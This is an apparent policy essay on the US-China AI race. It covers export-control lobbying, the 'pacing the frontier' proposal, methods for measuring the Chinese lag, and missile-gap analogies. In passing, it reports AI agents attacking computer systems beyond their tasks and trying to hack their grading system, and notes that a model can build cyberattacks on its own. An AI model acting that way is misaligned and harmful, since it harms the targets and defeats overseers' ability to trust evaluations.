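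Anthropic has used the same argument to support a different request. In December 2025 its witness, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the biggest controllable factor that could let China "close the gap". He also criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly, although he had advised the Biden White House on technology. In 2026 Anthropic published a paper with two scenarios for 2028 and urged democracies not to make it easier for China to catch up. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* summarises the evidence, including an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would have only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. Anthropic said Chinese models were close behind partly because of smuggled chips and partly because of distillation, which is training one model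 on another's outputs.

These documents show what the companies asked for, but it is harder to show that the companies changed anyone's mind. Transformer describes close ties between companies and officials, such as White House advisers who had worked for Scale AI or Andreessen's firm, and large donations to Trump's inauguration fund. The Pentagon's request for AI funding also more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, while Palantir and Scale AI were pressing for an increase. But the Pentagon had its own reasons to worry about Chinese technology, and in 2019 it was the Secretary of Defense who urged the companies to work on military AI.

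Transformer discloses an interest of its own. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for much of the research and many of the fellowships behind Biden's export controls, and has close links to Anthropic. The article criticises both, so the funding does not seem to have softened its criticism.

Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about export controls on chips, and each favours the policy that would help it, as the Air Force and the Army did in 1960. Their interests therefore can't show which of them is right. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with the companies that would buy the chips, wants stricter controls. Since September 2025 it has also refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, which loses it customers and suggests that its position is not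 only commercial.

Some of the claims can be checked with rough arithmetic. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the proposed safety rules would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. A loss of 2 per cent would reduce a tenfold advantage to 9.8. The estimate is a blogger's guess, but the true effect would have to be many times larger for a law like SB 1047 to give China the lead. The calculation does not cover a deliberate slowdown of the whole industry, which could reduce the advantage much more.

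### The same rivalry as a limit on slowing down

In September 2026, several of the people who had warned about China asked for such a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He called this "pacing" and said it did not mean stopping technical progress.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults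 could take over the whole internet.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult.
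- The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

On the second step, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, he argued, China could pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps dominate democracies militarily. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and discusses the passage.

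The size of the lead therefore matters a great deal to Amodei's plan. He hoped for an extra year or two of safety work. If American companies are six months ahead and would reach some dangerous level of ability in a year, they could take eighteen months instead, and China would arrive at about the same time. To gain two years, they would need a much longer lead or a Chinese agreement to slow down as well. Wanting to slow down is therefore a reason to favour export controls, and it gives people who already favoured them, as Amodei did, a new argument.

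The argument also depends on Chinese companies continuing at full speed while American ones slow down. mtslive's *America First* suggests that the United States could slow down alone, because no other country can produce a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time. The case for needing China's agreement rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, as Anthropic says, slower American progress would leave them less to copy, and a month of American delay would shorten the American lead by less than a month, though nobody knows how much less.

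Critics faulted the plan from both sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who had posted that week about the importance of winning. Bauschard agreed with Amodei that the United States could not simply stop, but complained that he had not explained how a better model would lead to military domination, since someone still has to build the drones, train the units and supply them. Bauschard also thought a large American lead could be dangerous, because Chinese leaders who expected to fall permanently behind might act first, for instance against Taiwan. This is close to the reciprocal fear that Thomas Schelling described in 1958.

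### Altman, Musk and the others reply

Amodei's rivals agreed with him within hours, according to an Axios timeline reproduced by Mok (2026) in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman followed at 12.30 with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Huang had rejected a slowdown two days earlier, a position that Parekh (2026) reports and shares in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

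The executives were under some pressure to respond. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) notes that an Anthropic researcher had resigned a few days earlier and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Mok thought the replies almost seemed coordinated, though he did not doubt the concern was real.

They also had commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead. But that would give Musk and Altman a reason to refuse, and they agreed. They may have hoped to use the time to catch up, or to avoid looking reckless. They may also have been frightened by the same events as Amodei. Their agreement is modest evidence that the danger is real,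 but almost no evidence that they will slow down. Outsiders can judge that only from what the companies do, so Amodei's first step matters more than the replies.

OpenAI's position had changed a lot since March 2025, when it cited China as a reason to go faster. Anthropic's had changed less. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, thought Amodei was stirring up a cold war while denying it, and noted that Amodei had just described his own position on China as "hawkish". Wanting to slow down is consistent with wanting to stay ahead, but the second aim makes it harder to persuade China to join the first. Amodei had published a second essay by December, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its proposals for legislation, including audits and a speed limit meant to stop AI from taking over its own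 development entirely.

### The talks of September 2026

The two governments were already discussing AI when Trump received Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily, in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

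Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that after the summit both governments announced they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November. The channel resembles the 1963 hotline. The governments did not agree to limit anything. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) describes the competition over technology as unresolved.

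Bessent had used the rivalry in both ways. Earlier in 2026 he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the United States and China expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report of the speech, notes that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The American government had thus accepted that China was close enough to be worth talking to, while its president still saw the American lead as a reason not to slow down.

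### What Chinese developers say about themselves

Leading Chinese developers have often described themselves as behind. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that people spoke of a gap of one or two years, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American ones in the next three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said the gap might be widening, even though his company had gone public that week and he had good reason to sound more confident.

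DeepSeek made the most specific admission in April 2026, when it wrote in its technical report on V4, its main new model, that its development was about three to six months behind the most advanced models. The estimate came from tests of reasoning, on which V4 beat slightly older American models and fell a little short of the newest. It therefore covers only reasoning and publicly available models. American companies may have had better unreleased models, in which case the true lag was longer.

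An admission like this deserves more trust than a boast like Khrushchev's. DeepSeek wants users and talented staff, so it would normally gain from seeming to have caught up. V4 is also an open-weight model, so outsiders can download and test it, and they would soon have exposed a false claim to lead. DeepSeek still has an interest in making the admission. Chinese developers who say that they are behind for lack of chips are making a case for more government help and looser American controls, and a company that looks less threatening may attract fewer restrictions.

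Official Chinese plans give little support to the idea of a national sprint towards AGI. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the government's main plan for AI, which is about using AI throughout the economy. This omission is weak evidence, because a government with a secret project would leave it out of a published plan. Transformer also reports that the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which is stronger evidence because a state sprint would need to do so. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, do say they are pursuing AGI.

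Chinese engineers can feel they are in a race without thinking they are winning it. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expected AI to match his own skills within six months or a year. Liu wrote that if he slacked off, other companies would develop their models anyway, so he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He also said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI cheaply with everyone, and especially did not want Anthropic to control it. Amodei had published his warning about a Chinese lead the day before Liu's post.

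## How the distance between American and Chinese AI is measured

People who say how far China is behind in AI usually answer in months. To get such a figure, an analyst picks a level of performance, such as a score on a test, and compares two dates:

lag at score *s* = date the rival reached *s* − date the leader reached *s*

The gap can be measured as the time between an American company reaching a score on a test and a Chinese company reaching the same score. The result depends on which test the analyst uses, which models they count and how they date each company's score. In 2026, people who made these decisions differently put the best Chinese models anywhere from two to nine months behind the best American ones, and a Chinese model led a few rankings.

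### A worked example

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that anyone could download and run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures its lag behind closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. It uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, which puts old and new models on a common scale. Kimi scored 337. The first closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on about 1 September, so the lag at that score was 64 days, or about two months.

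Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days, which he rounds to three months, for the same model. The 64 days are the time Moonshot took to match Anthropic's score. The 93 days are the age of that score on 3 December, the day he published, and this figure grows by one every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Both measures are reasonable, but an analyst who compares one company's 64 days with another's 93 will find a difference that comes only from the method of counting.

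Neither number covers the newest American model, because a lag can be measured only at a level the follower has already reached. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and no open-weight model had passed 337, so the lag for any score between 338 and 368 was still growing.

The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Artificial Analysis had tested K3.1 Pro before Moonshot published the weights. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), a Korean newspaper report from 26 October, listed the model fourth on another Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the best American model. Counting to the date of that report instead of the release of the weights cuts the lag from 64 days to 55.

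Companies also have models before they release them, as Raschka points out. Suppose an American company holds a model for four months before release and a Chinese company holds its own for one. If the American model comes out two months before the Chinese one, the companies are actually five months apart. If both companies wait equally long, the gap between release dates is accurate, but outsiders seldom know either delay. Even "released" can be ambiguous. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected security specialists, so an analyst could say either that the United States had reached that level in April or that the public was still waiting.

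### Eight months or two

The American government measures the distance itself through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier because it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, V4 Pro scored about as well as American models that were two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of three to six months.

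CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats the models as students and the test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI took the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and calculated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all of them. It gave equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

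V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

The gap was very uneven across the tests. Some of the percentages that CAISI reported were:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
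| School mathematics competition (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

All three models got nearly everything right in the mathematics competition, so the test could no longer show which was best. An analyst who used only such tests would conclude that China had caught up.

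The puzzle and software tests use questions that the public cannot see. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or because the questions are all over the internet, and scores then rise faster than ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found open-weight models roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private ones but 4 to 6 months on public ones. Such training probably explains part of this, but perhaps not all, since V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. Those challenges and the software test require long pieces of work rather than short answers, and the Chinese models may be worse at that.

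CAISI has a stake in the results. When it evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, the announcement from NIST, its parent agency, quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". But it committed to a set of tests in advance, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It has also reported shorter lags. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability comparable to that of a model from December 2025, six months earlier, and its hacking ability comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

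Testers can also underrate a model. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also switched off some of the safeguards that make the American models refuse certain tasks, so it measured abilities that ordinary customers could not fully use.

### Ahead and behind in the same month

Verdicts on Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, varied even more in July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the top American models on a ranking of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). In the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's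 Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. By Raschka's method, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. These results can all be true, because a model can be the best at front-end coding and months behind at hacking.

Forecasts of when the gap will close depend on the test in the same way. In *Prediction*, a post on an AI company's blog, Dborin extended the trend on one Artificial Analysis index and projected that open-weight models would draw level on 3 December 2026. But across 18 benchmarks, he found that the average lag had held steady at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on the index that Raschka used.

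Such trends mislead partly because old tests become too easy. Once the leader scores close to 100 per cent, the gap can only narrow. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore scored models separately for each period, setting the best result of the time to 100. In the earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5, but GPT-4o was already seven months old.

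Hacking has had more attention than most subjects because governments worry about it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, published a longer estimate for a newer model in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, wrote that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as could Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier.

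| Measured by | Chinese model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
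| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Building attacks | About 5 months |

The estimates of the lag in hacking are fairly close, considering that four organisations made them with different tests. They do not settle whether Chinese models are especially weak at hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, while Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking than the four months on its general index.

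### Price and copying

All these figures compare the best models regardless of price, and a customer with a fixed budget might get a different answer. CAISI looked for American models that did about as well as V4 Pro on public tests without costing much more per token (the unit of text that developers charge for), and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's ability scale and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, a difference within the margins of error. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven tests that CAISI could compare, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent more. China was level with the United States or slightly ahead at that price in the spring of 2026.

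Distillation makes the lag harder to interpret. In a joint congressional report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If that is right, the lag partly measures how fast Chinese companies can copy. Copying can bring a follower close to the leader, but it leaves less to copy as the gap closes, so a shrinking lag would be poor evidence that China was about to overtake the United States.

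The lag should also grow if the copying stops. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If American companies block distillation and the lag hardly changes, copying mattered less than the committee thought.

### Open against closed is not China against America

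CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Raschka, Epoch AI and UK AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones. In late 2026 the two comparisons produce similar results because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. That split results from business strategy and could change.

American companies also publish weights. By Raschka's method, Amazon's Ergo scored 323 and was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December 2026. That put the best American open-weight model about three months behind the best Chinese one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, but that gap was between two groups of American companies.

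Chinese companies can also keep models closed. If Moonshot sold its next model only as a service, the measured gap between open and closed models would widen even though Chinese ability had not changed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because only revenue pays for further investment. A company that gives its weights away may struggle to earn that revenue.

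A change in the gap between open and closed models is weak evidence about the distance between American and Chinese AI. On its general index, Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. America's lead may have grown by a month, but the same change could appear if the leading Chinese developers took a few weeks longer to publish their weights.

### What a month is worth

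Three months sounds short, but how much it matters depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, a research group that measures the length of task an AI model can complete, reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. METR expresses the length as the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. A lag then converts into a ratio of task lengths:

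ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

The ratio is about 1.8 for a lag of three months and about 3.85 for a lag of seven. The best public models in METR's report could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, so a model three months behind would handle tasks of up to about 15 hours, and a model seven months behind would handle tasks of up to about 7 hours.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) had made a similar calculation in September from METR's earlier data. It found a lag of 4.4 months between open and closed models and a ratio of 1.74, which follows from a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would give a ratio of 2.3. A rival's lag in months can therefore stay the same while the gap in ability grows, if progress speeds up.

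Mozilla also estimated that open models were doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. If both rates had continued, open models would have caught up in about eleven months. METR's newer estimate, based partly on different tasks, is that the leading models are doubling slightly faster than Mozilla estimated for open models. At those rates, open models would never catch up.

The conversion depends on several assumptions:

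- The lag is the same on METR's tasks as on the test that produced it. Raschka measured his on a general index and Barry on hacking, so applying either to software work is a guess.
- The doubling time stayed constant over the whole lag. If progress was slower at the start, the ratio is smaller.
- Success half the time is the right standard. A user who needs a model to succeed 99 times in 100 can trust it only with much shorter tasks, and the ratio between two models may be different there.

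Even if all three hold, a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful. It might be far more than twice as useful to someone whose task takes 20 hours, and no more useful to someone who only wants a letter translated.

### Nine times the chips

A lag compares the best single model on each side. It leaves out how many copies each country can run, how many experiments its researchers can try and how quickly it can train the next model. All three depend largely on compute, where the American advantage is much larger.

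In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, the writer Dan Wang says American companies lead by six to nine months and the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. He gives the ratio as a round number in a list of American strengths. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, uses a compute ratio of nine to one and bases further calculations on it.

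The two ratios are closer than they look. Calculating either one means adding up chips of very different speeds and deciding which country to assign them to. Wang writes that Chinese companies rent chips as well as smuggle them. Suppose American companies own 90 units of compute and Chinese companies own 10, a ratio of nine to one. If the Chinese companies rent 2 of the American units, counting by user instead of owner gives 88 to 12, or about seven to one. Anthropic's estimate that Huawei would have 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing capacity in 2026 implies a ratio of twenty-five to one, but it compares two chip companies, and Chinese developers also use Nvidia's chips.

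China has the advantage in other resources, such as electricity. By Wang's figures, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. The extra power matters little while China lacks the chips to use it, but it could matter a great deal if China began making good chips in large numbers, which Wang thinks is at least a decade away.

Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. This is far less than the ninefold national advantage, presumably because more companies share the American total. He then estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers cannot split their work perfectly into parallel parts. His figure is close to the square root of 3.5 (1.87). If speed rose more slowly, for example as the 0.3 power of compute,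 the advantage would shrink to about 1.5.

He also considers how much compute would be left for using AI after research. If China devoted half its compute to research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This assumes that American companies together use no more compute for research than Chinese companies do. If three American companies each used as much for research as all of China, the ratio would be 15 to 1.

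Parrack concludes that the United States has enough of a lead to pace the frontier, since its real advantage is several years of compute rather than a few months of research. He says this could change if, for example, the Chinese government pooled its companies' compute while American companies stayed divided, or if export controls failed during the slowdown.

### How a short lag and a large stock can both be true

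A country with a ninth of the compute could be only a few months behind, because reaching a given score takes less compute as methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed falls tenfold in a year. A company with 3.5 times less compute than the leader would then need about six and a half months to match the leader's score. A country with nine times less, all of it in one project, would need about eleven and a half. A follower who can copy from the leader will wait less.

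This makes a lag of six or seven months unsurprising and a lag of two or three somewhat harder to explain. According to a summary of his post by 4o4-ai, Lambert was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had. He also thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. If so, the tests understate the lag.

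If Chinese companies matched the best American model tomorrow, the lag would be zero, but the United States could still run about nine times as many copies. That advantage could be small or overwhelming, depending on the use. A single good model might be enough to design one weapon or find one flaw in a program, but the number of copies matters more for doing the work of millions of people.

### What outsiders can observe

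Anyone with enough computers can examine Kimi K3.1 Pro directly. American analysts had no source this direct on Soviet missiles, and in 1960 none of them could examine an SS-6. CAISI downloaded V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran them on its own servers, so it did not need the Chinese developers' cooperation, and the developers could not switch models during the test. Laboratories in other countries can repeat the work.

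The results show that Chinese companies can do at least this well, but not how much better their unreleased models are. They also depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models. The House Homeland Security Committee believes that China's strategy of giving models away has already reached the stage of making money from them. If this leads companies to keep their best models closed, foreign testers will have to test them through the companies' own services, where they can check less.

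Company accounts give some idea of what a developer can afford. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, too little to buy many advanced chips. But by July 2026 investors valued the company at about $65 billion, so it could raise far more than it earned.

To estimate China's total compute, analysts can add up chip sales, the output of Chinese factories and the number of chips smuggled in. The smuggling figure is the least reliable because there are no published records of it. Analysts can check the total against the power capacity of data centres, which they can estimate from satellite photographs of the buildings, substations and cooling equipment. A site that can use 100 megawatts can power about 70,000 chips if each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

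A photograph of a data centre's roof does not show whether the chips have arrived, whether Nvidia or Huawei made them, or whether they are training a frontier model or serving videos. It also does not show which company is renting the chips, and a Chinese developer may be renting them from another country. Analysts should notice a very large programme that needs new data centres, because these are large and take a long time to build, but they could easily miss one that used chips already installed in ordinary data centres.

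Military use is harder to observe than compute, because an army can run a downloaded model on its own computers without telling anyone. The House committee's report has one annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force and another that is classified. Readers can therefore check CAISI's public scores but not all of the committee's evidence about what the models are for.

Theft would be harder still to detect. Parrack warns that American companies are not on course to protect their models from a foreign government. If Chinese spies copied the weights of an unreleased American model, the lag could almost disappear immediately without changing the published scores or the satellite photographs. None of these methods reveals what Chinese leaders intend to do with better AI, or whether they would slow down if the United States did.

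## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Writers who doubt the warnings about Chinese AI often compare them to the missile gap. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares the alarm over DeepSeek to the alarm over Sputnik, and *Do We Have an AI Gap?* makes a similar comparison in response to a senator's worries about Chinese dominance. The missile gap shows that intelligence agencies, politicians and journalists can all be wrong about a rival at once. But it was one forecast among many, and some of the others underestimated a rival.

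### The writers who make the comparison

Vagle, a law student at Stanford, published his article in October 2026, a month after Dario Amodei called for slower progress. He disputes the argument that slowing down would let China win the AI race, which he thinks misreads Beijing's capabilities. That argument is a forecast of what China would do if the United States slowed down, not a claim that China already leads. Analysts could use satellites to test the missile forecasts of 1960 within about a year, but nobody can fully test this forecast unless the United States slows down.

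The longest version of the comparison, Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), predates the current alarm and was written for people who work on the risks of AI. Belfield argued that in both the missile gap and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, well-meaning experts pushed for a "sprint" against a totalitarian enemy, and the enemy then decided not to sprint. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year, a share worth about $84 billion when he wrote. He feared that AI experts would one day ask for a project on that scale because they thought an opponent had more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first.

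Daniel Ellsberg recalled working seventy-hour weeks during his first summer at RAND in the late 1950s. He and a colleague did not join the generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. This struck Belfield, who had heard people in AI safety say the same about their own pensions. The likeness suggests that both groups were sincere and that colleagues reinforced each other's fears. People facing a real emergency would probably behave similarly, so the likeness is not evidence that either group was wrong.

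He also thinks the United States got ICBMs about five years earlier because of the missile gap. That is hard to accept, because the country was already developing Atlas, Titan and Polaris before Sputnik. The gap increased the number of missiles more than it sped up the arrival of the first ones.

Belfield and Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, then wrote a shorter and more cautious article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). They borrowed the term "suboptimal arming" from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who uses it for a buildup that poorly fits a country's security situation. They accepted that some sprints are justified and that some mistaken ones do little harm. To reassure readers about China, they pointed to the strength of the United States and its allies in chips, research and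 talent. Those are mostly inputs to AI, and the article appeared before Chinese companies had come within months of the best American models.

Belfield and Ruhl also quote Missy Cummings, an expert on AI and autonomous systems, who warns that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily. Its rivals may then spend heavily trying to copy something that does not exist.

*Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'*, a 2023 RAND paper by the engineer Christopher Mouton, takes its title from *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which an American general worries that the Soviets will have better mine shafts to shelter in after a nuclear war. RAND's own analysts had spent years planning against Soviet missiles that did not exist. Mouton listed the gaps that Americans now fear with China, in hypersonic missiles, microelectronics, AI, information warfare, cobalt and even "agility". He wanted officials to work out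 which gaps matter for security instead of treating every one as a threat to the country's existence, but he did not call the fears ridiculous.

Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, Shanahan (2023) warned senators that exaggerated claims and misunderstandings about other countries' military AI were feeding a "dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion". He rejected the idea that America had lost a race to China, whose armed forces had similar trouble putting AI into wide use. He did not mention missiles, but he asked the intelligence agencies for regular assessments comparing the two countries, the kind of comparison that American intelligence did not make during the missile gap. Despite his concern about misjudging rivals, he also wanted much more money for military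 AI and said the United States could not risk slowing down.

### Six parts of the missile gap

Claims about an AI race resemble the missile gap when they concern things outsiders cannot examine, but not when they concern models that Chinese companies have released.

| Part of the missile gap | Claims about released Chinese models | Claims about unreleased models, military AI and future plans |
|---|---|---|
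| Thin evidence | Differs | Matches |
| Assumed intentions | Does not arise | Matches |
| Interested sources | Matches | Matches |
| A bluffing rival | Differs | Unknown |
| Slow correction | Differs | Unknown |
| Spending that outlasts the error | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence on released models is much better than anything the Americans had on Soviet launchers, because Americans can run a released Chinese model themselves, whereas they could not test a Soviet missile in 1960. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) gives an example. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team asked the most advanced American models to help investigate. The models refused because their developers had trained them not to assist with break-ins, so the team ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines instead.

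The evidence on everything else is limited. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* that China operates models it has not made public, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than it looks. American companies have unreleased models too, and outsiders do not know which country is holding back more capability, although people usually mention secret Chinese models as a reason for alarm.

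Cummings's warning about fakery applies mainly to this part of the comparison. A government could film a swarm of drones and announce that no human was steering it, and foreign analysts would struggle to prove otherwise. A company that publishes a model's weights can fake little, although it can inflate some scores by training on the test questions. Hiding ability is also as easy as faking it, because a company only has to keep a model private.

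Assumptions about Chinese intentions resemble the old assumptions about Soviet ones. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. He found that very intelligent people in the industry would admit they were not experts on China and then defend an American strategy that depended on the claim that Chinese leaders won't slow down.

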